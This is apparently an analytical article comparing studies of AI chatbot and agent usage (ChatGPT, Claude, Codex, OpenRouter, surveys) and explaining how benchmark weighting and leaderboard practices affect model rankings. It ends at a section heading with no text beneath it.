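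Anthropic studied 998,481 individual tool calls from its API, made by agents that other companies build on Claude. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Long coding jobs make many calls, so software's share of agents is smaller than its share of calls. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. That share was lower for complex work (67%) than for very simple work (87%), partly because approving every step of a long job is impractical.

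Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If these were spread evenly, a job with 100 tool calls would still have about a 55% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992^100). In practice they probably cluster in certain jobs, such as customer service, and many coding jobs may include none. Anthropic also can't tell whether every action was real. It believes that many apparent data thefts in the sample were safety tests, and it doesn't know whether the financial trades that Claude ordered went through.

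### Codex inside and outside OpenAI

OpenAI released Codex in April 2025 as a coding agent, and people now also use it to draft documents and analyse data. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that its weekly users increased more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026. They compared how much three groups of people use Codex and ChatGPT:

| Group, in the 28 days to mid-June 2026 | Active users who used Codex | Output tokens that came from Codex |
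| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Business and enterprise accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

Among personal accounts, fewer than one user in 100 used Codex, but those users generated about a sixth of all tokens through it. The average Codex user must therefore have generated at least 20 times as many tokens through Codex as the average ChatGPT user did through ChatGPT. Among business and enterprise accounts, the average Codex user generated roughly eight to ten times as many.

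Some ChatGPT conversations include agent work, and some Codex sessions are just questions and answers. In one week of June, Codex used a tool in 60.3% of turns and ChatGPT did in 21.9%.

Codex has grown faster among people who aren't developers. Johnston and colleagues classified users by their requests, because OpenAI doesn't know most customers' jobs, and checked the method on a small sample of OpenAI employees. It labelled more than 90% of the engineers as developers and more than 90% of the sales staff as general knowledge workers. However, Codex use is still more concentrated in software development outside OpenAI than inside it.

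The paper reports that OpenAI's median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and its median researcher more than 50 times as many. Tokens measure how much text the models wrote, including code and drafts that people discarded, so these figures don't mean that lawyers did 13 times as much legal work.

Johnston and colleagues present agent use at OpenAI as a preview of what it may look like elsewhere once the obstacles to adoption are small. OpenAI's staff have no limits on use, know the models well and can learn from the people who build them. They are a useful example of what happens when access is easy, but a weaker guide to other workplaces, where the tasks differ and nobody has a stake in the product's success. Johnston and colleagues are OpenAI employees or paid contractors, and other OpenAI staff reviewed the paper.

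People have been giving Codex larger tasks as well. Between the start of 2026 and June, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours increased nearly tenfold. These times are estimates, and the measure is sensitive to how often people use Codex. If a fraction p of requests are this large and someone sends n requests, the chance that at least one is large is

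1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each request has a 0.1% chance of being of this kind, someone who sends 10 requests has about a 1% chance of sending at least one, and someone who sends 100 has a 9.5% chance. The share of users who send at least one could therefore rise nearly tenfold if people sent ten times as many requests, even if the typical request stayed the same. More ambitious requests probably explain some of the increase, since Johnston and colleagues also report that requests have become more complex, but we can't tell how much from this figure alone.

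### How one session can contain hours of work

Suppose the Sydney shop changes its payment provider, and its developer tells an agent to update the ordering system. The agent reads the code, plans the changes, edits 30 files, runs the tests and fixes what fails. In 40 minutes it finishes work that would have taken the developer a full day. In a log that counts sessions or human messages, this task counts as one, the same as a question about what VAT stands for.

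Recording the elapsed time helps but can still understate the work. Agents can hand parts of a job to other agents that run at the same time, and more than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. Three agents working in parallel for 40 minutes each do two hours of work in 40 minutes of elapsed time. A faster model would also shorten the session without doing less work.

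In API data, an update to an ordering system might appear as hundreds of short requests. Anthropic notes that Claude Code splits coding work into small API calls, and that Anthropic's classifier labels each call as a separate task. Reading a file, correcting an error and running a test could count as three tasks, although the developer asked for only one thing.

Session boundaries also depend on people's habits. One developer may keep a session open all week for ten unrelated jobs, while another starts a new one whenever the agent gets stuck. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which is enough time for either habit. To measure how much work people hand over, researchers would have to identify complete jobs and estimate, usually with another language model, how long each would take a person.

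### Agents outside coding

Johnston and colleagues also summarise two studies of Perplexity, a company that started with an AI search engine. A 2025 study of its browser agent, which can click through websites for the user, found people using it for office tasks, learning, shopping, media, careers and travel. Early agent use was therefore broader on Perplexity than in Claude's API traffic, probably because a browser agent appeals to people who never write code. A 2026 study compared Perplexity's search product with Computer, its more autonomous agent, on matched tasks. Computer did much more of the work and finished sooner. People also attempted a wider range of tasks with it.

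Researchers without access to any company's logs can study the instructions that people write for their agents. A *skill* is a file that tells an agent how to do a particular job, such as preparing a monthly sales report. In the Codex study, 26.6% of users used skills. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) argues that a skill is better evidence of delegation than a chat message, because writing one takes effort and shows that the author expects to hand over the task repeatedly.

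The researchers started with 3.8 million skill files from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and kept about 888,000 work-related descriptions in English. They turned each description and each O*NET task into an embedding, then calculated each task's average similarity to all the skills. They scored each occupation by averaging the results for its tasks, giving more weight to the important ones. Computer programmers scored highest, followed by software testers and management analysts. Oral surgeons, podiatrists and drywall tapers scored lowest.

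The highest and lowest rankings are believable, but the method measures how similar the wording is more directly than how much work people delegate. Industrial production managers rank slightly above web developers, yet people are unlikely to have handed more factory management than web development to agents. A likelier reason is that O*NET describes managers' tasks in general terms, such as reviewing and coordinating, that also appear in many skill files.

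Lee and colleagues also found that their scores followed estimates of what AI could do more closely than they followed actual use of Claude. They conclude that people build agents where the technology works reliably. The shared method may explain some of this, since one of those estimates came from a language model scoring the same O*NET tasks, while the Claude figures came from conversations. The files aren't enough to test their conclusion, because people can publish a skill and never run it. The 3.8 million files came from fewer than 200,000 accounts, an average of about 19 each, and GitHub doesn't show which ones people use.

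## Why usage studies give different pictures

Programming makes up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages but more than half of the tokens on OpenRouter. Games and role-play make up 0.4% of ChatGPT messages, while role-play makes up about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models handle on OpenRouter. All four figures can be right because the ChatGPT figures count messages, the OpenRouter figures count tokens, and they cover different users and periods. The two role-play figures also use different definitions.

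Percentages also don't show how large each service is. According to Chatterji and colleagues, people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so 0.4% would be about 72 million a week. Aubakirova and colleagues' whole dataset has about 100 trillion tokens. At the late-2025 average of 5,400 tokens per request, that is roughly 19 billion requests, or about one week of ChatGPT messages. Earlier requests were shorter, so the true number is higher, but even at 2,000 tokens each it would be 50 billion, or less than three weeks of ChatGPT messages.

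### What each study counts

Suppose a service receives 100 requests. Ten are for coding and have 20,000 tokens each, and the other 90 have 2,000 tokens each. The coding requests total 200,000 tokens and the others 180,000, so coding is 10% of requests and 53% of tokens.

More generally, if coding is a fraction r of requests, and coding requests are L times as long as the others, then

coding's share of tokens = rL ÷ (rL + 1 − r).

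Programming prompts on OpenRouter are three to four times as long as general ones, so if programming accounts for half of the tokens, it accounts for about 20–25% of requests. That is still five or six times its 4.2% share of ChatGPT messages. Counting tokens instead of messages therefore explains a good part of the difference in programming's share, but the two services must also have different users.

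Length explains much less about role-play, because prompts outside programming are fairly short.

Measuring usage by spending gives yet another result. Suppose two models each handle half of a service's tokens, but one costs $15 per million tokens and the other $1. The expensive model would account for 94% of the spending. A free model would account for none, however many people used it. Aubakirova and colleagues use this measure inconsistently. They write that Anthropic's models account for more than 60% of programming *spend* for most of the period, but the chart they cite is labelled as a share of programming *requests*. Anthropic's models could have a much smaller share of requests than of spending if they cost more than average.

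Occasional uses look larger when a study counts users instead of messages. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports, from the same log, that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages are about healthcare and that one in four weekly users asks about it each week. If every user sent the average of about 26 messages a week, and each message had a 5% chance of being about health, about 74% of users would ask about health in a given week. The actual share is far lower, partly because many people send only a few messages and partly because health questions come in bursts. These figures imply that users who ask about health in a given week send an average of about five health messages that week.

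User counts usually measure accounts rather than people. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's weekly user total may be slightly too high because one person can have several accounts or devices.

### Whose use each study covers

After accounting for length, most of the remaining difference comes from the *sampling frame*, the set of users, products and dates from which a study draws its sample. For example, the 52% figure for role-play covers only open-weight models. Across all models on OpenRouter, role-play is probably closer to 30% of tokens, and less than 60% of that falls under the narrow label of role-playing games. That still leaves about 18% of tokens, compared with 0.4% of messages in ChatGPT. Companies that run role-play apps buy access to models through services like OpenRouter, so one popular app can add millions of similar requests. Its users may never open ChatGPT for that purpose.

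The ChatGPT study excludes several groups, which skews its results in different directions. Excluding business accounts makes work look less common. The study also excludes people who use ChatGPT without logging in, as the United Nations University points out in its summary. They probably ask more quick personal questions than account holders do, so excluding them makes work look more common. Excluding under-18s presumably lowers the share of homework and perhaps of role-play. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the combined effect, because OpenAI hasn't published figures for most of the missing groups.

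Usage studies also cover different countries. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in another paper titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their full chat histories, about 203,000 conversations. Work made up 18.5% of the Indian conversations, compared with the 27% of messages that OpenAI reported worldwide. This gap doesn't show that Indians use ChatGPT less for work, because the researchers recruited through Clickworker, a site for small paid online jobs, and many participants were students. Their work conversations were often about CVs, job applications and ways of earning money online. An office in Mumbai would produce a different mix, and OpenAI's study would also have missed it if it had a business account.

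Studies of the same product can weight countries differently depending on how they sample. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Copilot, sampled up to 250 users per country and dropped light users. The cap makes countries easier to compare, since Iceland can count as much as India. But a simple average of that sample would describe regular users in the average country, while a random sample of messages would mostly describe heavy users in large countries.

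People use different chatbots differently, even when the same method is used to classify their conversations. *ShareChat* (2025) applies one classifier to conversations that people shared publicly from five chatbots. Information seeking made up 63.3% of messages on Perplexity, which is built around search, compared with 42.8% on Grok, 38.3% on Gemini and 34.2% on ChatGPT.

Information seeking was much more common in the shared ChatGPT conversations than in OpenAI's own logs, where it made up about 21% of messages in the 2025 study. Writing made up 10–11% of the shared conversations, less than half its share in the logs. People are probably more willing to share an interesting answer than an email to their landlord. Some of the gap may also come from the classifier, a small open model that matched human labels 82% of the time.

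Pooling many sources doesn't remove the problem. Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, which combined 24,521 conversations from seven datasets, covering 52 models and about 5,000 users. Shayne Longpre, one of its leaders, told Guo that "no single company report tells the whole story". The Observatory is useful for comparing models, but its overall percentages depend on how many conversations each dataset contained. If the largest dataset came from programmers, for example, the percentages would be skewed toward programmers' uses.

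### One request under two sets of categories

A request for an erotic scene between two rival chefs, mostly in dialogue, would count as writing in one study and as role-play in another. OpenAI's published classifier instructions define "write_fiction" as crafting poems, stories or other fictional content, and OpenAI reports that label under writing. Aubakirova and colleagues count creative dialogue as role-play, along with everything that Google's classifier marks as adult.

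OpenAI's list has no label for sexual content. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) criticizes recent company reports for never mentioning such content, and suggests that companies have little financial reason to be open about it. That may be so, but with these labels, erotic stories would be counted simply as writing whatever OpenAI's motives were, although OpenAI also chose the labels.

Definitions of work differ in less obvious ways. Suppose the owner of the Sydney shop opens a new conversation by asking, "How does depreciation work?" OpenAI's classifier has no other context, so the question looks like tutoring and probably counts as unrelated to work. In the Copilot study, a language model first describes the user from their conversations, and the classifier receives that description. The classifier is also instructed to look for the user's goal and not to assume that someone who is learning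 is a student. Given a description of a shop owner, it could reasonably label the question as work.

The Copilot study's definition of paid work includes searching for a job. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella use Anthropic's definition, which covers tasks related to the user's profession. A student's first job application could therefore count as work in the Copilot study and as personal in theirs.

The number of categories also matters. OpenAI divides messages into work and non-work, while Anthropic separates coursework from personal use. In the donated histories, 55–64% of conversations were personal, depending on the country, and about another fifth were coursework, so roughly 80% were unrelated to work. OpenAI's figure for non-work is 73%. Comparing that figure with the personal share alone would make the donors seem more focused on their jobs than OpenAI's users, when they were less so.

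Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also defined "expressing" more narrowly than OpenAI, which uses it for everything that is neither asking nor doing. They limited it to sharing emotions, statements or reflections, and added an "other" category for the rest. They then gave each conversation the most common label among its messages. By the end of their data, expressing had reached about a fifth of conversations in every country, compared with 11% of messages in OpenAI's study. One of the researchers read 400 of these conversations and found that nearly all of them also contained a request. In one, the user listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does. OpenAI's definition would put that question under asking, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

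### Dates and moves between products

The programming figures cover different periods. The 4.2% is an average for messages from May 2024 to June 2025, while the figure of more than half is from OpenRouter's last few weeks of data, in November 2025. Programming's share was growing fast on OpenRouter, so comparing its latest figure there with an average from a longer, earlier period widens the gap.

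A category's share of messages can also fall while its total grows. Fortune (2025) reported that work fell from 47% of ChatGPT messages in June 2024 to 27% a year later. But Chatterji and colleagues found that the number of work messages grew to 3.4 times its earlier level, while the number of other messages grew to eight times.

New products move tasks from one log to another. Between August 2025 and February 2026, computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% as a share of Claude chat and rose by 14% as a share of Anthropic's API traffic, which includes much of Claude Code's use. Someone with only the chat log would see coding decline and the work become less valuable. Anthropic estimates a task's value from the average hourly wage of US workers who do it. The average for chat fell from $49.30 to $47.90 between its two latest reports. Anthropic attributes the fall mostly to an increase in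 simple factual questions and to coding moving to the API, so a programmer who switched to Claude Code would have contributed to the fall while doing the same job.

Researchers can separate changes in habits from changes in the user base by following the same people over time. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the first three active months of 449 users with their last three, typically 20 months apart. Expressing rose by 13.7 percentage points and asking fell by 10.6. New users can't explain the rise in expressing, and its definition didn't change, so the trend is more reliable than the level of expressing. The trend only describes people who kept using ChatGPT for at least a year.

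### Usage logs compared with surveys

Surveys count people, while most usage studies count messages or tokens, so their trends and broad patterns are easier to compare than their exact figures.

Work and personal use both grew, and personal use grew faster, in both the ChatGPT logs and a nationally representative survey of US adults under 65. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run the survey. In August 2025, about 49% of respondents had used generative AI outside work, up from 36% a year earlier, and about 37% had used it for work, up from 33%. Deming also worked on the ChatGPT study, but the two studies use separate data.

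The gap in work use between the survey and the ChatGPT study is smaller than it looks. In the survey, 75% as many people use AI for work as use it outside work, while the ChatGPT study found fewer than 40% as many work messages as non-work messages. But the survey counts people, so one person can belong to both groups, and someone who asks one work question a week counts as much as someone who asks fifty. The survey also includes staff who use their employers' accounts, whose messages the ChatGPT study leaves out.

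Surveys and logs also show that a minority of people account for much of the use. In a Gallup survey of more than 22,000 US workers in autumn 2025, 12% used AI at work every day, about a quarter used it at least a few times a week, and nearly half used it at least a few times a year. If the daily users used it on 20 days a month, those who used it a few times a week on 10, and the other users on one, the daily users would account for about 60% of all days of use. Use is similarly uneven in the donated ChatGPT histories, where the mean was 162 conversations per person but the median was 60, and a quarter of people had 15 or fewer.

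The wording of a question alone can produce a large gap between survey and log figures. *OpenAI suggests ChatGPT play doctor* (Bove, 2026) reports an OpenAI survey in which three in five Americans said they had recently used AI for health questions. In OpenAI's logs, a quarter of each week's users ask about health. Over four weeks, the share who asked at least once would be 25% if the same people asked every week and 68% if a new random quarter asked each week. The word "recently" is compatible with any figure in that range, and the survey also covers other AI tools.

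People may also leave out uses that embarrass them. Ling, Kale and Imas, in *Underreporting of AI use*, note that survey estimates of AI use in the same setting can differ by up to 40 percentage points. They asked 338 university students about their own use and then about other students' use, because people may answer more honestly about others. About 60% said they used AI themselves, but the students estimated that almost 90% of their peers did, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*. When asked how often they used it, the students most commonly answered zero to one day a week, while their median answer for other students was four to five days.

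The researchers take this as evidence that students hide their own use. That is plausible, since Kale describes a fear of looking dishonest or unable to do the work. But as KQED points out, the students could also be overestimating other students' use. A student who sees ChatGPT open on several laptops in a lecture will remember those more easily than the laptops without it. The gap doesn't show which answer is more accurate.

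Usage logs include messages that people might not admit to sending in a survey. Surveys are therefore most likely to show less use than logs for things people may be embarrassed about, such as coursework, sexual role-play and emotional support. It is less clear whether surveys understate or overstate use for paid work, because employees may hide it from a manager who disapproves or exaggerate it to one who has set a target. People probably forget brief, routine requests most often, because few could say how many emails they had a chatbot reword last month.

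Researchers could measure these errors by asking people about their use and checking the answers against those people's usage records, as Anthropic has begun to do with a survey of Claude users. With donated histories, researchers could make the same check across a person's whole time on ChatGPT, and participants could donate records from more than one company.

### The main studies side by side

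| Study | Unit | Population | Dates | Who or what is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatterji and colleagues, 2025 study | Message | Logged-in adults on consumer ChatGPT plans | May 2024 to June 2025 | Business, education and API use; people who opted out of training |
| OpenAI, Signals | Message | Adults with individual ChatGPT accounts | July 2024 to September 2026 | Enterprise accounts; Codex |
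| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | Conversation | Consumer Copilot users | January to September 2025 | Business and school accounts |
| Anthropic, chat | Conversation | Claude.ai users | One week in February 2026 | Coding that has moved to Claude Code |
| Anthropic, API | One request and its reply | Anthropic's direct API customers | The same week | Customers who reach Claude through another company |
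| Aubakirova and colleagues | Mostly tokens | OpenRouter customers | November 2024 to November 2025; topics from May 2025 | Direct purchases from providers; models run locally; for topics, customers who didn't share prompts |
| Johnston and colleagues | Users and output tokens | Codex and ChatGPT users, including OpenAI staff | To June 2026 | Users of other companies' agents |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | Conversation | 1,252 paid volunteers in four countries | December 2022 to February 2026 | Most office workers; people who use only other chatbots |

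## How benchmark tasks compare with the tasks people bring

A company choosing a model will often start with a single number, the model's average score over several kinds of task. If the model scores s₁ on the first kind, s₂ on the second, and so on up to s_K, its average is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K,

where each *weight* w is that kind's share of the tasks, and the weights add up to 1. The designers of a benchmark set the weights when they decide how many questions of each kind to include. Someone could take the weights from a usage log instead, and a different model might then come first.

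Suppose model A scores 90 on coding and 70 on everything else, while model B scores 70 on coding and 80 on everything else. If coding makes up 40% of the tasks, A has the higher average, 78 to 76. At 4%, which is close to programming's share of ChatGPT messages, B leads 79.6 to 70.8. The models tie when coding makes up a third of the tasks.

If model A were better than model B at every kind of task, no choice of weights could put B ahead. Weights can affect the ranking when each model is better at some tasks, and they matter most when the overall scores are close.

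The difficulty of a benchmark's questions affects how much each type of task influences the ranking. If the designers swap in harder coding questions and both models' coding scores halve, to 45 and 35, A's lead in coding shrinks from 20 points to 10. Coding then has to make up more than half of the tasks, rather than more than a third, for A to come out ahead. Two benchmarks with the same share of coding can therefore favour different models.

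In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) say that an average benchmark score should estimate a model's expected performance over Q, the probability distribution of tasks it might face. A fixed set of test questions does this only if its mix resembles Q. A shop owner in Sydney and a software company have different Qs, so no single way of weighting the tasks is right for everyone. Dhar and colleagues add that even the right average can mislead, because two models may have the same average when one fails on trivial tasks and the other fails only on the hardest ones.

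### Common uses without a benchmark

A use that no benchmark tests has a weight of zero. Miller and Tang (2025) looked for such uses in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*. They started from a study of more than 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, took the tasks on which ChatGPT could save the most time, and sorted them into six uses. They then matched these uses to the 100 most common O*NET tasks in about four million Claude prompts. Those tasks made up just over half of the prompts. Finally, they reviewed the benchmarks that AI companies cited when releasing models, and searched more widely for benchmarks that tested the remaining uses.

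| Use | Example | Share of prompts in the top 100 tasks | Closest benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical assistance | Write faster code | 65.1% | WebDev Arena |
| Reviewing work | Check an email for tone | 58.9% | None |
| Generation | Write a bakery's "About us" page | 25.5% | Chatbot Arena, creative writing |
| Information retrieval | Find the price of mangoes in Australia | 16.6% | SimpleQA |
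| Summarisation | Give the main arguments of a web page | 16.6% | MRCR |
| Data structuring | Convert references from Chicago to APA style | 4.0% | None |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one task can involve several uses.

The gap for reviewing work is probably smaller than it looks in the table. Miller and Tang count "modify existing software to correct errors" as both technical assistance and reviewing work. Claude's users did a lot of programming, so much of the 58.9% is likely to be debugging, which coding benchmarks do test. There is better evidence of a gap in reviewing prose, such as the tone of an email or the argument of an essay.

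In other places, the table overstates how well the benchmarks match what people do. MRCR tests whether a model can find pieces of information planted in a long synthetic text. A model could do that well and still write a poor summary of a report. Most of the coding benchmarks on the companies' lists used only Python, and several tests of knowledge used multiple-choice questions, which few people type into a chatbot.

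The list of benchmarks dates from May 2025, and some of the gaps have narrowed since. Later that year OpenAI released GDPval, a benchmark in which the model produces professional work, such as a legal brief, for tasks from 44 occupations.

A benchmark's name is also a poor guide to its contents. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches more than 20 collections of benchmarks for questions that match a described use. Far fewer questions matched "programming in Go" than "programming in Python". A company that writes its software in Go would learn little from a high "programming" score about how well a model would handle its work.

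Diddee and colleagues also searched benchmark questions for uses derived from Clio's clusters of real Claude conversations. For school-style subjects such as law or high-school maths, 89% of the top 20 results were at least partly relevant, compared with 56% for concrete requests such as tips for winter gardening. The researchers suggest that benchmarks contain few questions close to such specific requests. Part of the difference comes from their method, because they took the list of subjects from existing benchmarks, which were bound to contain good matches.

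Two tasks that look the same can also be different work. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, give the example of compiling a table of figures from a set of reports, which could be the last step of an analysis or a check during an audit. They also distinguish between writing a grant review from a prepared file and writing one after searching a whole archive for the evidence. A benchmark that supplies the prepared file leaves out the search. They want benchmark designers to state which activity a test represents and what materials it provides, because a benchmark named after a profession can include very little of that profession's work.

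### Jobs, chats and API traffic

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of benchmarks with work. It compares 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with all 1,016 occupations in O*NET. GPT-5 matched a sample of 10,288 tasks to fields of work and to skills. Human annotators checked 90 of the matches and agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

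Computing dominated the benchmark tasks. Wan and colleagues summarise Wang and colleagues' result as 39.7% of benchmarking effort going to mathematics and coding, against 3.5% of US jobs. Wang and colleagues themselves put computing's share of employment at 7.6%. The lower figure seems closer. The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* gives 5.2 million computing workers, a number taken from the study's own chart, which is about 3.4% of the roughly 155 million US jobs. On either figure, computing's share of benchmark tasks is at least five times its share of jobs.

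*Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, another summary of the study, reports 8,622 benchmark tasks for computing and 3,186 for office and administrative support, which employs 18.2 million people. Computing has more than nine times as many benchmark tasks per worker.

Some of this mismatch is reasonable, since language models can't do physical work such as cutting hair. But Wang and colleagues estimated how much of each field's work is digital and found almost no tests for several highly digital fields. Management is 88% digital but received 1.4% of the tasks, and legal work is 70% digital but received 0.3%. They attribute the imbalance mainly to convenience, since designers can state a programming task in a few sentences and check the answer automatically, which is much harder for a decision about whom to promote.

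The study measures effort imperfectly. To save money, Wang and colleagues stopped sampling a benchmark once new tasks added little variety, so they included only 300 of WorkArena's 16,833 tasks but all 220 of GDPval's. They also didn't weight benchmarks by how widely they are used. The shares therefore reflect what designers have built, and developers may pay attention to a narrower set.

Jobs are only one possible source of weights, and usage logs give very different ones. This table applies several of them to models A and B:

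| Source of the weights | Share for computing | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent benchmarks | 39.7% | 77.9 | 76.0 |
| US employment | 3.5% | 70.7 | 79.7 |
| ChatGPT messages, 2025 study | 4.2% | 70.8 | 79.6 |
| Claude chat, November 2025 | 36% | 77.2 | 76.4 |
| Anthropic's API, November 2025 | 52% | 80.4 | 74.8 |

The categories don't match exactly, because the ChatGPT figure covers only programming and the Claude figures include mathematics. Even so, the mix of benchmark tasks is far from that of employment or ChatGPT use, and much closer to that of API traffic. Claude chat is also close to the benchmarks, because so many of its users are programmers.

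These benchmarks test agents, so the fairest comparison is with how people use agents. The Decoder points out that the benchmark mix fits that use fairly well, since software makes up nearly half of agents' tool calls through Anthropic's API. But the match may be partly circular. If developers improve agents on the tasks that benchmarks measure, people will use agents for those tasks, and the benchmarks will then seem justified by the usage logs.

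Workers' wishes are another possible source of weights. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) built the 130 agent tasks in *JobBench* from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated how much they would like AI to take over each of their duties. One GDPval task for reporters has the agent edit an article from a packet of sources. The reporters surveyed most wanted help checking facts against reference material, so the *JobBench* task has the agent compare water-quality data and official guidance from several years. Li and colleagues also favoured occupations with high total wages and dropped duties they couldn't turn into digital tasks.

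### Tests made from real conversations

Designers can avoid inventing questions by taking them from users. Chatbot Arena's visitors type their own prompts, and the site turns their votes between pairs of anonymous answers into a rating for each model, similar to the Elo ratings of chess players. In an Elo system, the chance that voters prefer A to B depends on the difference between their ratings R:

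P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400)).

A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes.

In the Chatbot Arena, how much each kind of task counts depends on what visitors choose to type. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, describes these visitors as a large community of model enthusiasts, so the prompts are real, but the mix of tasks isn't typical of what people at a bank or a school would ask. Visitors also have little reason to check a long answer carefully before voting.

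Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, criticise the Arena for a different reason. They found that a few companies could test several versions of a model privately, publish the best score and withdraw the others. In the most extreme case they report, one company tested 27 versions privately.

Suppose 27 versions of a model are equally good, and chance alone gives their ratings a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, enough to make a model that wins 50% of votes appear to win 53%. That difference matters little against a weak rival, but it could decide the order at the top of the table. A company can reasonably test many versions, since some may really be better, but publishing the same votes it used to pick the winner biases the rating. Fresh votes on the chosen version would remove that bias, but they wouldn't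 help if the company had tuned the model to the tastes of the Arena's visitors.

LMArena, the organisation behind the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It thanked the researchers, said it planned improvements as a result of their discussions, and described its mission as evaluation "grounded in real-world uses". That description is fair for the Arena's questions, because people really did ask them, but the criticism concerns which scores the public sees.

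WildBench takes its questions from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) lists it among several benchmarks whose designers picked small sets of difficult prompts from that collection. This selection leaves out a lot of ordinary use. In the paper's random sample from WildChat, 3% of the conversations consisted of a single greeting.

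If all the models handle easy prompts equally well, leaving those prompts out doesn't change the models' ranking, but it exaggerates the gaps between them. For example, if two models do equally well on 90% of requests and score 50 and 70 on the rest, a test of only the difficult requests shows a 20-point difference, while the average difference across all requests is two points.

EconEvals, the benchmark collection by Wan and colleagues, sorts real questions by the work they represent. The researchers searched 4.5 million public conversations for ones that matched O*NET's detailed work activities. Checking every conversation against all 2,087 activities would have cost too much, so they:

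1. used embeddings to find the 200 activities with the most promising matches;
2. retrieved the 300 most similar conversations for each task within those activities;
3. had cheap language models reject poor matches and more expensive ones check the remainder;
4. removed homework, jokes and questions that a text-only model couldn't answer.

This left 143 activities, about 7% of the total, with at least 50 questions each, at a cost of roughly $770. When the researchers checked 50 of the matches by hand, 91% were right. They estimate that an exhaustive search would have found at least 50 questions for 806 activities, or 39%, which means the public conversations contain too few usable questions for most kinds of work.

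The 143 activities also leave out the two most common ones in Anthropic's data, improving software and tutoring students, although they include similar ones. Together, they cover about 31% of the Claude use that Wan and colleagues could classify.

For the remaining work, Wan and colleagues had a language model invent the questions. The model plays a worker, and an "interviewer" asks for a prompt that saved nearly all the time the worker would have spent on a task. A second model checks whether the prompt is realistic and answerable. If the prompt fails, the interviewer asks for one that saved less time, and so on. This produced questions for every activity in O*NET. Wan and colleagues estimate that their questions for the occupations in GDPval cost less than $1,000, while GDPval's own questions cost more than $500,000. They concede that GDPval's tasks are better because they test tool use,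 web searches and finished documents.

### Whether new weights change the ranking

Wan and colleagues scored ten models by having another model compare their answers with those of a reference model, OpenAI's o3-mini. The rankings were similar across the 143 activities. In 37 of them, one model led by a statistically significant margin, and in 35 of those the leader was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b.

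This is good evidence against expecting too much from reweighting. If one model is best at advising clients, keeping records and writing code, it is the best choice however common each activity is. Real models may rarely have opposite strengths, as the invented models A and B do.

The finding also seems to extend beyond the activities that people bring to chatbots. Wan and colleagues used invented questions to compare the rankings for 20 of the 143 activities with those for 20 others. The average *Spearman correlation* between the rankings was 0.86 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). The correlation between rankings from real and invented questions about the same activities was lower, at 0.67, so the source of the questions may affect the ranking more than their subject does.

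With 50 questions, a win rate of 50% has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so most of these benchmarks can't tell two good models apart. In 106 of the 143 activities, no model had a clear lead. Wan and colleagues left out some expensive models to save money, and the ten they tested ranged from very cheap to fairly strong. The weakest models come last at almost everything, which makes the rankings more likely to agree.

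The same judge scored every activity, which could also make the rankings look alike. If it gives higher scores to long answers with neat tables, a model that writes them will rank high in both legal advice and stock control. It is a little surprising that gpt-oss-120b beat o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro so consistently, and this kind of scoring may be part of the reason.

The models differed most in instructing and advising, and least in checking and keeping records. A business that mainly wants help with records could therefore choose a cheaper model and probably lose little in quality, even if the ranking of models is the same for everyone.

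Other researchers have seen rankings change a great deal. In Diddee and colleagues' tests of knowledge about Hinduism, models that came top on multiple-choice questions fell almost to the bottom when they had to choose the best ending for a passage. This is compatible with EconEvals, which changed the subject but kept the format and the judge constant. Together, they suggest that the form of a question can matter more than its topic. If so, benchmark designers should match both the subjects in a usage log and the way people ask, including the vague instructions, pasted documents and follow-up questions of real conversations.

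On JobBench, the ranking of two close models can depend on how the groups of tasks are weighted. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, both running in Claude Code, scored 36.9 and 36.7 on the main set of tasks. But Opus 4.6 did better at office and administrative work (47.3 against 38.4), while Sonnet 4.6 did better in the arts (54.9 against 42.8). An insurance office and a design studio could sensibly choose different models based on these scores, but the main set has only 65 tasks in seven groups, or about nine per group, so a few lucky results could produce gaps this large.

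These results suggest that reweighting rarely gives a weak model a strong score. It is more useful for choosing among the few models a buyer would seriously consider.

### Replaying conversations on an unreleased model

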